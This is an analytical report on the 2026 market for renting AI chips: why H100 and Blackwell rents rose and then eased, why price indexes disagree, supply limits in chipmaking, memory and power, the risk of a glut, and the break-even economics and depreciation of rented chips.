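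H100 rents rose even though Blackwell should have made the chip less desirable, because an old chip's rent depends on whether renters can get a new one instead. Take the two hypothetical chips from earlier, an old one that produces 7.2 million tokens an hour and a new one that produces 21.6 million. If anybody can rent the new chip for $6 an hour, nobody should pay more than $2 for the old one, because it does a third of the work. If the new chips sell out, a company that can earn 60 cents per million tokens has to choose between the old chip and no chip. An hour of the old chip's output is worth $4.32 to that company, so the chip's rent can more than double.

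While new chips are scarce, a chip's rent depends on how much its output is worth to the renter who would drop out first if the price rose, not on what the owner originally paid for the chip. When new chips become plentiful again, the $2 ceiling on rent returns.

Some work also suits older chips. The H100 can still offer the best value for training, while the largest mixture-of-experts models run best on the newest systems. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, from September 2026, compares 11 open-weight models with eight closed ones. The cheapest open-weight model at a given level of ability completed a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model cost. Companies that ran such models themselves on rented chips could produce a million output tokens for 12 to 35 cents if they kept the chips fully busy. This demand gives older chips customers who don't need the latest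 hardware.

*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) shows that chip rents and token prices moved in opposite directions through 2026. This complicates the argument that rent depends on what a chip's output is worth, because falling token prices should make it hard for rents to rise. By Ornn's measure, the average price of Anthropic's tokens fell from $1.46 per million in late August to 75 cents in late November, while B200 rents rose by 48%. For rent to remain the same share of revenue, providers would have to sell about 2.9 times as many tokens per chip-hour.

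Better software can account for some of that near-tripling in three months. Cached input can account for more, because it takes very little chip time and so lowers the average token price by more than it lowers revenue per hour of computing. But neither seems likely to explain the whole increase. Some renters were probably accepting thinner margins, or renting chips for work that brings in no immediate revenue.

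### Who wanted the chips

SemiAnalysis identifies coding agents as the most visible source of new demand. One person can run several at once. Annualised revenue at Anthropic, whose Claude Code is among the most widely used coding agents, rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion by spring 2026. Revenue is only a rough guide to chip use, but Anthropic would have had difficulty serving growth on that scale with the capacity it had planned a year or two earlier.

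Better open-weight models brought a different kind of customer to the chip rental market. Companies that had bought tokens from OpenAI or Anthropic could now rent chips and run models such as GLM and Kimi K2.5 themselves, or pay a specialist host to do it. Image and video generators also added to demand early in the year, since users tend to make many versions before keeping one.

Investors, rather than customers, funded some of the demand. Newly funded AI laboratories spent much of their capital on chips for training before they had anything to sell. Established developers also train models and run experiments on the clusters they use to serve paying users, which leaves less capacity for those users' requests. Both groups weigh the rent against their funds and the risk of falling behind, so a short-term drop in token prices may not make them rent less.

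The autumn figures suggest that this second kind of demand mattered. Ramp, a corporate-spending platform, found that its customers' spending on tokens jumped 42% in July but grew only 1.5% over August and September combined, and 1.65% in October. B200 rents climbed fastest during those months of slower growth. Ramp's data cover tens of thousands of American businesses but exclude consumers, foreign customers and the developers' own use, so the comparison is rough. Still, growth in business spending does not look like the main reason for the autumn rise in rents.

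Fear of a shortage also raised demand. Customers who doubt they could get a machine back will keep paying for it even when they have little use for it. Cloud companies that expected hardware prices to rise bought early, which pushed prices up. Some renters split up their clusters and sublet the parts. None of this shows up in a rent index, which treats hoarded chips and busy ones alike. But hoarded chips can return to the market quickly once their holders stop expecting prices to rise.

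SemiAnalysis based much of this account on its own dealings and on contacts who, it admits, are immersed in AI. Its survey is good evidence that rents rose, but its ranking of the causes is closer to informed opinion and does not measure how many chip-hours each group used.

### Why the indexes disagree

In spring 2026, some measures of H100 rental prices showed a steep rise while others showed little change, sometimes even when they came from the same firm. Between October 2025 and March 2026, SemiAnalysis' contract price rose by 38% and its composite index fell by 1%.

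| Index | What it measures | Change |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, one-year H100 contract | Monthly survey of more than 100 buyers, sellers and brokers | Up 38%, October 2025 to March 2026 |
| SemiAnalysis, H100 composite | Hourly prices from clouds and marketplaces, combined with survey data | Down 1%, October 2025 to March 2026 |
| Silicon Data, H100 | Mainly on-demand rents | Up 10%, December 2025 to January 2026; little change in March |
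| Ornn, B200 | Completed deals | Up 48%, late August to late November 2026 |

The composite was flat largely because it collects posted prices, which rarely change. It gives hyperscalers the most weight, so it hardly moves until one of them changes its prices. In March, on-demand H100s still had a posted price even though customers could not get them. The index also rejects implausible jumps and, when a source misses an hour, carries its last accepted price forward for a while. These rules keep out errors, but a real overnight change in a posted price may look like an error at first.

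A contract survey avoids this problem because it is based on what people say they agreed to pay. But it appears only once a month and depends on honest answers from people with an interest in the price. The reported rents also vary widely. In March they ranged from $2.00 to $2.70 for the H100, so two customers could sign similar contracts in the same week at quite different rents.

Longer contracts usually come at a discount, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that they were not always cheaper in April, according to Silicon Data's forward curve, an estimate of where on-demand rents are heading. Some companies were so worried about future supply that they paid more than the current rent to secure it. An index of short rentals would not have included that premium.

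Rents also depend on cluster size. Online marketplaces mostly offer single machines or small groups, which are enough to run a modest model. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips joined by fast links, which scattered machines cannot replace. Falling marketplace prices are therefore weak evidence of what a large cluster costs, and the two can move in opposite directions. Prices for the same chip can vary widely. In April the composite index put the B200 at $3.68 an hour, about a quarter of the $14 that customers were paying for it on Amazon's spot market that spring.

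Averages across different chips are even more misleading, because they also change with the mix of chips. Suppose a cloud company rents out equal numbers of an old chip at $6 and a new one at $12, for an average of $9. It then cuts the rents to $5 and $11, but adds enough new chips to make up nine-tenths of its fleet. Its average rent rises to $10.40 even though both chips now rent for less.

On December 1 Platts, the division of S&P Global known for its oil and gas prices, launched daily price assessments for American rentals of the H100, H200, B200 and B300, according to *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026). Platts assesses each chip for both on-demand and interruptible rental, and quotes each rental type per chip-hour and per million output tokens, making 16 prices in all. These prices don't cover long contracts, which account for most of the money spent in this market.

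### Signs of easing in November

SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, became one of the largest suppliers in the AI chip rental market in 2026, partly because it could not link its Colossus 1 data centre to its other sites. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, citing Bloomberg, attributes this to connection delays and mismatched chips. SpaceX rented the facility to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. The deal has since expanded, and Anthropic is due to pay $3.1 billion a month from December.

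In the last week of November, SemiAnalysis told clients that SpaceX had cut the rent on small clusters of Blackwell chips by 20% to 35%, from $15–$15.50 an hour to $10–$12. The cut brought small customers down to roughly what Anthropic and Google already paid. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, interprets this as the end of the scarcity premium for smaller renters. SemiAnalysis also saw "signs of a broader pricing cooldown", only weeks after it had recorded rising rents.

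The same note said that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX was already offering them to other customers from early 2027 at about $5 an hour per chip, 23% below Ornn's price of $6.53 for completed H200 deals. The discount may partly reflect an expectation at SpaceX that rents will fall, as some commentators concluded, but a customer renting 50,000 chips would expect a bulk discount in any market, and until that month SpaceX had charged its small customers far more than its large ones. At $5 an hour per chip, the cluster would bring in about $180 million a month, or 6% of what Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX in December, so the decision not to renew hardly shows that Anthropic is retreating from renting chips.

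Ornn's indexes are better evidence because they cover many companies that rent out chips. By late November, rents for all three of the newer chips Ornn reported on had fallen from their peaks.

| Chip | Peak | Implied peak rent | Late November rent | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | Mid-October | $14.30 | $10.87 | 24% |
| H200 | November 11 | $7.77 | $6.53 | 16% |
| B200 | November 8 | $9.95 | $9.07 | 9% |

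The B300's rent fell furthest, although it is the newest of the three chips. If older chips lose their value once newer ones become available, the H200's rent should have fallen furthest. The B300 had peaked first and at the highest price, so perhaps it carried the largest scarcity premium. None of these falls requires a collapse in demand, because by the formula above, at an elasticity of 0.5, rents drop by 17% if supply outgrows demand by only 10%.

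Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, disputed the gloomier interpretation, saying on November 28 that rents were falling for groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer but rising for some tightly connected clusters, and that SpaceX's average rent was going up (EconoTimes, *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises*, 2026). As the seller, he has an interest in reporting higher rents, and an average can rise because the mix of chips has changed. But his distinction between small and large clusters is plausible, since buyers cannot easily substitute one for the other.

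Musk and Anthropic also give different accounts of whether Anthropic will keep renting from SpaceX. Anthropic executives told analysts in November that the company's lease would not run beyond the middle of 2027, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). Musk replied that Anthropic had told him it would very probably continue and wanted much more capacity. Neither statement is a long-term commitment, because the agreement can end on 90 days' notice after early 2027. Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month under a deal that runs until June 2029, and Musk says Google has also asked for more capacity.

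SpaceX had particular reasons to cut its prices early. Many of its leases are short, and it expects a large delivery of Nvidia's next generation of chips in 2027, so it stands to lose more by waiting than most companies that rent out chips. Other sellers were also under pressure. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply". New American rules that block Chinese companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres may add to it, if owners redirect those chips to customers in the United States.

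Brokers said in early December that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to offload servers they had committed to but no longer needed, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*. Hoarding during the shortage would explain this, since companies that rented extra chips for fear of going without now have a reason to rent them out before rents fall further, especially if they have take-or-pay contracts.

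Rents are still far above their level of a year ago. SpaceX's discounted price of $5 an hour for an H200, which is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, is more than twice the $2.35 an hour that a one-year H100 contract cost in March. The two prices come from different sources and kinds of deal, so the true increase could be much smaller. SemiAnalysis does not think the market has peaked. It assumes a rent of about $12 an hour for the GB300, one of Nvidia's top systems, in its model, and it considers SpaceX's new prices high enough for new Blackwell clusters to earn a good return.

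## How long can the shortage of compute last?

The supply of advanced AI chips will probably stay tight through most of 2027, because the main new factories that could ease the shortage start production between early 2027 and 2028. Rental prices could fall sooner if growth in demand slows.

An AI cluster needs processors, memory, a building and electricity to run, so the scarcest of these limits how quickly new clusters can start working. Companies that have already bought the others can't use them until the missing one arrives.

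### Chip manufacturing and packaging

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced chips for Nvidia, AMD and the cloud companies that design their own. *AI Token Futures Market* (Xing, 2026) estimates that TSMC needs about 24 months to expand its capacity. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company's two most advanced manufacturing processes, 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre, were still in short supply in September. Nvidia and Apple take most of the output.

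TSMC doesn't normally add capacity for a chip generation after reaching its target, but it is making an exception for 3-nanometre chips. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) gives the schedule from the company's October earnings call.

| New 3-nanometre factory | Planned start of production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional factory | First half of 2028 |
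| Japan, second factory | 2028 |

TSMC is also converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips, and it expects to more than double its 2-nanometre capacity in 2027. A new factory takes time to reach full output, and its chips must then be packaged and assembled into servers, so a factory that opens in the third quarter of 2027 will add little compute to the rental market before 2028.

TSMC has been more cautious than its customers. In October it raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44% but left its capital budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). That budget is $60 billion to $64 billion, about a twelfth of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend this year. Analysts' average forecast for TSMC's 2027 budget is $75 billion, but makers of chip-manufacturing equipment are also short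 of capacity.

TSMC expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. A supplier gains from predicting a shortage, because the prediction encourages customers to order early. But TSMC would be left with idle factories if it overestimated demand, and it says it has itself checked its customers' finances, construction progress and power supply. Its forecast therefore deserves more weight than one from a company that only rents out chips.

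Packaging is a separate bottleneck. TSMC's CoWoS process mounts a processor and its memory side by side on a shared base, with very short connections between them. Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, reports that the company's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July. This shortage may ease before the manufacturing shortage, because outside packaging companies are expanding and Intel sells a competing process called EMIB.

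### Memory

AI servers use ordinary DRAM to hold the data they are working on and NAND flash to store files. They also use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked DRAM chips placed next to the processor so that it can read a model's parameters very quickly. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM, including HBM, so when they switch a factory line to HBM, less ordinary DRAM is left for other buyers.

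Global DRAM revenue rose 24.5% in the third quarter of 2026 to more than $192 billion, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Samsung was still the largest seller but lost market share, while SK Hynix grew fastest of the three main producers. Almost all of the past year's growth came from higher prices. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites an estimate from the research firm Counterpoint that revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments had grown by only about 4%. Those figures put the average price at about 4.5 times what it was a year earlier.

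Prices are now rising more slowly. The market-research firm TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to rise 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). For 2027, it forecasts increases of 5% to 10% in the first quarter, 3% to 8% in the second and no more than 5% in each of the last two. Compounded, these increases would make DRAM 8% to 31% more expensive at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around the middle of the year. Neither forecast includes a return to 2025 prices.

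TrendForce also expects HBM4, the next generation of HBM, to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. There are eight gigabits in a gigabyte, so the memory for a processor with 288 gigabytes would cost roughly $6,900 to $12,700.

Memory prices can rise more slowly even while memory is scarce. Nearly half of purchases fall under long-term agreements that cap the price, according to 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026), and makers of phones and computers are struggling to pay more. In Han's *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (2026), industry sources say that supply from the leading manufacturers will shrink by 30% to 50% over the next two to three quarters. TrendForce expects total shipments to keep growing, so a cut of that size probably falls on buyers without long-term agreements, much as the shortage of chips falls on renters without long contracts.

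More expensive memory can cancel out much of the benefit of better processors. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash account for 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026. If we use that share as a rough cost breakdown, a $100 cluster includes $47 of memory. Suppose that a year later, better technology lets a company do the same work with 23% less of everything, the annual saving implied by Epoch AI's estimate of chip progress.

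| Change in memory prices | Cost if the work needs 23% less memory | Cost if the work needs as much memory as before |
|---|---|---|
| None | $77 | $88 |
| Up 8% | $80 | $92 |
| Up 31% | $88 | $102 |

The last column may be more accurate for serving a large model, since the model's parameters take up the same number of gigabytes on any chip. In that case, a 31% rise in memory prices would make the new cluster slightly more expensive than the old one. The example uses memory's share of all capital spending, including buildings, so memory's share of a server's cost would be higher.

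The 47% estimate is high but possible. It would mean that the four big American companies spent about $99 billion on memory in the third quarter, equal to half of the world's DRAM revenue, before counting flash. TrendForce's forecast for 2027 is much harder to believe. TrendForce expects total spending to rise by 50% and memory's share to reach 68%, so spending on everything else would fall by about 9%. Google put about 35% of its technical investment into data centres in the third quarter. If it did so again in 2027 and spent 68% on memory, it would have nothing left for processors. TrendForce published the forecast in August, when memory prices were climbing faster than they are now.

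### Power and data centres

Xing estimates that a new data centre takes 18 to 36 months to build, and that expanding the power supply takes years. A large site needs a grid connection, and it needs transformers and switchgear, which manufacturers mostly build to order. Developers can avoid some of the wait by generating their own electricity with gas turbines, but just three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the large ones. SemiAnalysis reported in spring 2026 that AI demand had pushed up the prices of turbines, fibre-optic cable and space in other companies' data centres.

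It is harder to tell how far electricity is limiting the supply of compute today. TSMC sent its own staff to check construction and power supply at American data centres, and said in October that the feedback had been good. But Microsoft's capital spending in the July to September quarter was $45.2 billion, when it had expected more than $50 billion, partly because other companies were late in delivering capacity to it. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because particular sites can run months behind even when a national survey finds few problems.

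The shortage has given data center landlords more bargaining power. In *GPU云服务掀涨价潮*, 赵 describes older contracts that let a cloud company cancel six months' rent if a single rack of servers failed. Landlords are now softening such terms and adding harsh ones for tenants. Under one contract, a customer that rented a small part of a building would owe rent on the whole building for a period if it paid late.

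Some of the largest projects will open too late to help in 2027. Meta is taking a 20% stake in data centres in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. It will start paying to lease the Texas site in 2028 and the Louisiana site in 2029.

### What the largest buyers are spending

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks how their spending plans for the calendar year have changed.

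| Company | 2026 plan in January | 2026 plan in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | At least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

None of these companies has published a full budget for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely, which would be about 37% more than in 2026.

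Higher spending does not buy an equal amount of extra computing power. Amazon's spending plan for the year grew by $20 billion between January and July, and *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) attributes $20 billion of the year's spending to higher prices for memory and other components. The entire increase may therefore have paid for equipment Amazon already meant to buy. Accounting also affects the totals. Microsoft now assumes its buildings will last 25 years instead of 15, which moves more of its future leases into a category it excludes from capital spending (Directions on Microsoft, 2026).

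Physical quantities are a better guide, though companies disclose few of them. Microsoft added about one gigawatt of data-centre capacity between April and June and has doubled its total in two years, an average growth of 41% a year. By SemiAnalysis's conversion, a gigawatt could run roughly 480,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, but Microsoft also uses its data centres for ordinary cloud work.

Amazon installs one AI chip about every 14 seconds, according to 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. At that pace, it would install around 2.25 million a year. The count probably includes many of Amazon's own Trainium chips, so it is not comparable with a count of Nvidia chips.

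Money may limit this expansion. Over the 12 months to September, the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, was $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its market value in a day after its third-quarter results, and that Amazon's shares fell by about 7%. Both companies had missed profit and revenue forecasts, so AI spending was only part of the reason. If investors forced these companies to cut back, there would be fewer new chips to rent, but the companies would also want fewer for themselves.

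### The case for a shortage into 2028

Sellers of computing power say they have customers for nearly everything they can build. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said on October 23 that the company's large blocks of capacity were sold out for 2026 and "largely sold out" for 2027, and that "a good chunk" of 2028 was also sold, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Large AWS Capacity Blocks Are Sold Out for 2026* (2026). A week later he told analysts that customers take new chips almost as soon as Amazon installs them. Amazon's cloud business has a $578 billion backlog of signed orders. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply.

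Nebius customers have reportedly booked chips for the first half of 2028, in some cases tens of thousands at a time. The company could see its orders more than 24 months ahead, up from about 18. When it tested an auction for scarce Blackwell chips, customers paid 15% to 20% more than its highest earlier price. 赵 takes these details from a user of the social network X who relayed comments by Nebius's managers, so they are weaker evidence than Amazon's statements.

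Customers who book capacity in advance expect to need it or are afraid of going without it, but they may not use it all. A company that booked chips for 2028 at a high price can sublet them if its own business disappoints, and the cloud provider would still count them as sold. Rents can therefore fall even while order books are full. Much also depends on whether the AI developers with the largest bookings can pay for them.

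The physical evidence is stronger. Google has committed to $924 billion of future purchases, including equipment, inventory and energy, and has another $152 billion of obligations, mainly for leases that have not yet begun. TSMC and the memory makers cannot expand quickly, no matter how much their customers offer to pay. If demand for compute keeps growing at its recent rate, the shortage should last until at least early 2028.

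Bank of America has reportedly projected excess demand through 2029. That is a much bolder forecast, because all four of TSMC's new 3-nanometre factories should be running by then, and demand would have to exceed supply even with their added output.

### The case for a glut

High rents encourage all cloud companies to order more chips at the same time. Some of those orders come from neoclouds rushing to buy before hardware prices rise, as SemiAnalysis observed, so total orders overstate how much computing customers need. The new capacity then arrives all at once, one to three years later, whatever has happened to demand by then.

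The standard comparison is with telecommunications around 2000. Companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, often along the same routes, on forecasts that internet traffic would double every few months, but it was doubling about once a year. Engineers also learned to send many colours of light down a single fibre, which multiplied the capacity of cables already in the ground. Prices collapsed and most of the new fibre stayed unused for years, even though internet traffic kept growing. Global Crossing and WorldCom both went bankrupt in 2002.

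Better software is AI's equivalent of those extra colours of light, since it gets more tokens out of chips that are already running. Meta told investors in October that it expects to make Muse, its AI model, more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If it succeeds mainly through better software, the same chips could handle roughly ten times as much use. Whether Meta then needs fewer chips depends on how quickly use grows as the service gets cheaper.

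The comparison fails in other ways. Much of the fibre never had a customer, whereas cloud companies say their chips go straight into use. Several telecom companies could also lay as much cable as they could finance, while nearly all advanced AI chips have to come through TSMC. A chip glut would probably be shorter, because fibre lasts for decades while Google writes off its servers over six years. But chip owners would also have less time to wait for prices to recover.

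An invented example shows how delayed supply can overshoot. Customers want 120 units of compute at a rent of $5 an hour, but only 100 exist. At a price elasticity of 0.5, the shortage pushes the rent up to $7.20. Demand has been growing by 40% a year, and new capacity takes two years to arrive, so cloud companies order enough to meet expected demand of 235 units in year two. In year one, earlier orders raise supply by 40%, to 140 units. Demand also grows by 40%, to 168, so the rent stays at $7.20. In year two, any of the following could happen.

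| Year two | Demand at $5 | Supply | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand grows 40% again | 235 | 235 | $5.00 |
| Demand grows 20% | 202 | 235 | $3.67 |
| Demand grows 20%, and duplicate orders add a tenth to supply | 202 | 259 | $3.04 |
| Demand grows 20%, and half of the new capacity is late | 202 | 188 | $5.77 |

In the second case, the rent falls by 49% in a year even though demand keeps growing. Supply has to rise by 68% in year two to close the existing gap and keep up with expected growth, so if demand falls modestly short of the forecast, there is a large surplus. Rents fall by 31% even when the forecast is exactly right, because the shortage is over.

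The result depends heavily on price elasticity. At an elasticity of 2, the rent would start at only $5.48 and fall to $4.63 in the second case. The result depends just as much on the assumption that all the new capacity arrives on time. If half of it is late, the market is still short in year two despite the slowdown. Because TSMC is limiting the supply of chips, late delivery looks more likely in 2027 than a 68% jump. The risk of a glut is greater in 2028 and 2029, when the new factories and the largest data centres will be open.

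A surplus could appear in one part of the compute supply chain while other parts are still short. If processors remain scarce while developers finish their buildings on time, the first glut will be in data-centre space. If memory is in shortest supply, processors could pile up unused until more memory arrives.

### What forward prices and futures can reveal

A forward price is the rent that two parties agree today for chips the renter will use later. A futures contract is a standardised version of such an agreement, traded on an exchange. If the forward price for 2028 were well below the one for 2027, that would suggest traders expected the shortage to ease.

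Compute, like electricity, cannot be stored. An oil trader who expects higher prices next year can buy oil and store it today, which ties today's price to next year's. An hour of chip time is lost if nobody uses it, so the forward rent for chips can be far above or below the current rent.

A forward rent can differ from the rent traders expect. In electricity markets, according to research summarised by Xing, futures tend to cost more than the expected later price when demand is volatile and prone to spikes, because buyers pay extra to protect themselves. A forward rent of $6 for 2028 could therefore mean that traders expect $6, or that they expect $5 and buyers are paying another $1 for certainty. A forward rent also refers to a particular chip, so a low price for an H200 in 2028 might reflect plentiful compute, or newer chips that do the same work for less money.

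Xing described futures on cloud computing as "nascent" in March 2026, and those on tokens as non-existent, but some private offers serve as forward prices. SpaceX's discounted offer of H200s for early 2027 was weak evidence that rents would fall, while the Nebius auction and the premiums that some companies paid for later delivery in April suggested that rents would rise. These offers cover different chips, quantities and dates, so they don't provide a market forecast.

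A futures contract also needs a trusted price to settle against. A future tied to SemiAnalysis' composite index would not have protected renters when one-year H100 rental contracts rose in price in early 2026, because the composite barely moved. Platts' new daily prices may work better, but only for short rentals.

Xing proposes futures on tokens instead of chips. In his simulations, they reduce the volatility of an AI user's computing costs by 62% to 78% during a boom in demand. That result depends on the assumption that a boom raises token prices. In 2026, chip rents rose while the effective price of tokens fell, so a token future could have lost value in the middle of a chip shortage. Futures on chip-hours would be more useful for measuring expected scarcity, because token prices also fall whenever software improves.

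## Do the companies that rent out AI chips make money?

At the rents charged in early December 2026, a new Nvidia B200 earns back its purchase price in about nine months. Few cloud companies earn those rents on most of their chips, because they signed long contracts when prices were lower. Many neoclouds also pay heavily to borrow. CoreWeave made an operating profit of $207 million in the third quarter of 2026 but owed $846 million in interest.

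### The break-even rent

The owner of a chip breaks even when the rent covers running costs and repays the purchase price with the return that lenders and shareholders require. Suppose the owner sets aside an equal payment P at the end of each year for n years, and the required return is r. Those payments are worth P × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) ÷ r today. Setting that equal to the capital cost, K, gives a yearly payment of K × a, where:

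*a = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)*

There are 8,760 hours in a year, so a chip with utilisation u earns rent for 8,760 × u of them. If the chip costs O a year to run, then:

*Break-even rent = (K × a + O) ÷ (8,760 × u)*

K includes the chip's share of the server and network around it. O covers electricity, space, staff and repairs. For example, a hypothetical chip costs $40,000 to buy and $3,000 a year to run, lasts five years and is rented out 85% of the time. To earn a required return of 10%, the owner needs $10,552 a year for capital, or $13,552 including running costs. Spread over 7,446 rented hours a year, that comes to $1.82 an hour.

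CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) gives Ornn's rent for a B200 chip as $8.92 an hour, up from $6.38 three months earlier, and puts the payback time at about nine months. Nine months of unbroken rental at that rate brings in about $58,600, which implies a capital cost of at most about $59,000. Running costs are less certain. SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts with 24,000 of the newer GB300 chips, or about 2.1 kilowatts each, which comes to roughly $1,400 of electricity a year at American industrial prices. The table uses $6,000 a year to allow for space, staff and repairs as well.

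| Required return and chip life | Invented chip | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, six years | $1.64 | $2.63 |
| 10%, five years | $1.82 | $2.90 |
| 10%, three years | $2.56 | $3.99 |
| 15%, five years | $2.01 | $3.17 |
| 15%, three years | $2.76 | $4.28 |

Even the highest B200 figure is less than half the current rent. An owner who earned $8.92 an hour for one year at 85% utilisation would need only about $1 for the next four years to make a 10% return. That is why cloud companies were so eager to buy chips in 2026.

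Idle time can quickly undo this. At 50% utilisation, the owner of the invented chip needs $3.09 an hour instead of $1.82. If the chip sits in a warehouse for a year because the building has no power, the owner needs $2.27 an hour to recover $44,000 over the four remaining years. CFi.CN mentions a worry that chips will arrive faster than data centres can install them, and The Information found sellers with unsold servers in November.

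The formula also assumes that the rent stays level. If the rent falls by 25% a year, the owner of the invented chip has to charge $2.83 an hour in the first year to break even over five years, and by the fifth year the rent is down to 90 cents an hour. A long contract at a fixed price protects the owner from that decline, as long as the customer can keep paying.

### How long a chip keeps its value

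Accountants spread the cost of a chip over its expected useful life, usually in equal yearly amounts. The life they choose doesn't change the cash the chip earns, but it can turn a reported loss into a profit. At $2 an hour, the invented chip brings in $14,892 a year. If its owner depreciates it over six years, at $6,667 a year, the owner reports a yearly operating profit of $5,225 after running costs, a margin of 35%. Over three years, depreciation rises to $13,333 a year and the owner reports a yearly loss of $1,441. If the chip is worthless after three years, an owner using the six-year schedule has to write off the remaining $20,000 at once, which is more than the total profit reported until then.

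Most hyperscalers have lengthened the assumed lives of their servers since 2020, although Amazon shortened its own in 2025. *Mind The GAAP Again* (2026) collects arguments against assuming long lives. The investor Michael Burry argues that lengthening them artificially boosts earnings. Alphabet raised its 2023 earnings guidance by $3 billion after adding a year or two to the assumed life of its data-centre equipment.

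Burry does not think fully booked old chips refute him. He points out that airlines keep old planes for busy holidays, but those planes make little profit and are not worth much. An owner will keep renting out an old chip as long as the rent exceeds its running cost, which for the invented chip is 40 cents per rented hour. A chip can therefore be fully booked in its sixth year and still contribute almost nothing towards its purchase price.

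Critics also point to falling rents. Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, notes that owners were lengthening the accounting lives of their chips during the long fall in H100 rents up to October 2025. Even one-year contract rents, which fell less than the composite index, fell by about 25% a year. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in March 2025 of Hopper, the H100's generation, that "you couldn't give Hoppers away" once Blackwell was shipping in volume.

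He was wrong about 2026, when rental prices rose for the H100 and even the older A100. Defenders of six-year depreciation take this as proof that old chips stay useful.

Contract prices from SemiAnalysis allow a rough test of how long an owner needs to recover the cost of an H100. Suppose an owner bought one for $40,000 in October 2023 and rented it out on a new one-year contract every October, with the same running costs and utilisation as before. The rent would have been about $2.98 an hour in the first year, $2.00 in the second and $1.70 in the third. After three years, in October 2026, the owner would still have had about $7,300 to recover, including the 10% return, and would have needed $1.49 an hour in the fourth year to break even. One-year contracts had already reached $2.35 by March 2026, so four years would probably have been enough.

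Buying a year later made the investment much riskier. An owner who bought an H100 for $40,000 in October 2024 would still have had about $25,700 to recover after two years. Recovering it by October 2029 would take an average of about $1.79 an hour. That looks easy at 2026 rents, but it would be harder if newer chips became plentiful, because renters would pay for an old chip only in proportion to the work it does.

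Old chips have evidently lasted longer than the harshest critics expected, and a six-year working life looks realistic. But chips are unlikely to earn the same amount in all six years, because the strong rents of 2026 came from a shortage. Chips also break down. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, cites an annual failure rate of roughly 9% for data-centre chips, based on Meta's experience of training Llama 3. At that rate, only about 62% of chips would last five years without a failure, though owners can repair or replace many of the rest.

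### Spot rents and old contracts

A cloud company can raise prices only on chips that aren't already committed under fixed contracts. Two hypothetical clouds own the invented chip and start with an average rent of $2.10 an hour, 28 cents above break-even. The first has 90% of its rented hours under fixed contracts, and the second has 50%. The table shows what each earns per hour, after all costs, when the spot rent changes.

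| Spot rent | Cloud with 90% under contract | Cloud with 50% under contract |
|---|---|---|
| $2.10 | $0.28 | $0.28 |
| $4.20 | $0.49 | $1.33 |
| $1.05 | $0.18 | –$0.25 |

If the spot rent doubles, the second cloud's hourly income rises by five times as much as the first cloud's. If the rent halves, the first cloud still makes money but the second loses money.

CoreWeave resembles the first cloud. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in August that near-term capacity was "effectively sold out" (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites 'sold out' capacity*), so it had few chips to rent out at the much higher autumn prices. It benefits as old contracts expire and it signs new ones. SpaceX has many short leases, so it had more to gain when rents rose and has more to lose now that they are slipping.

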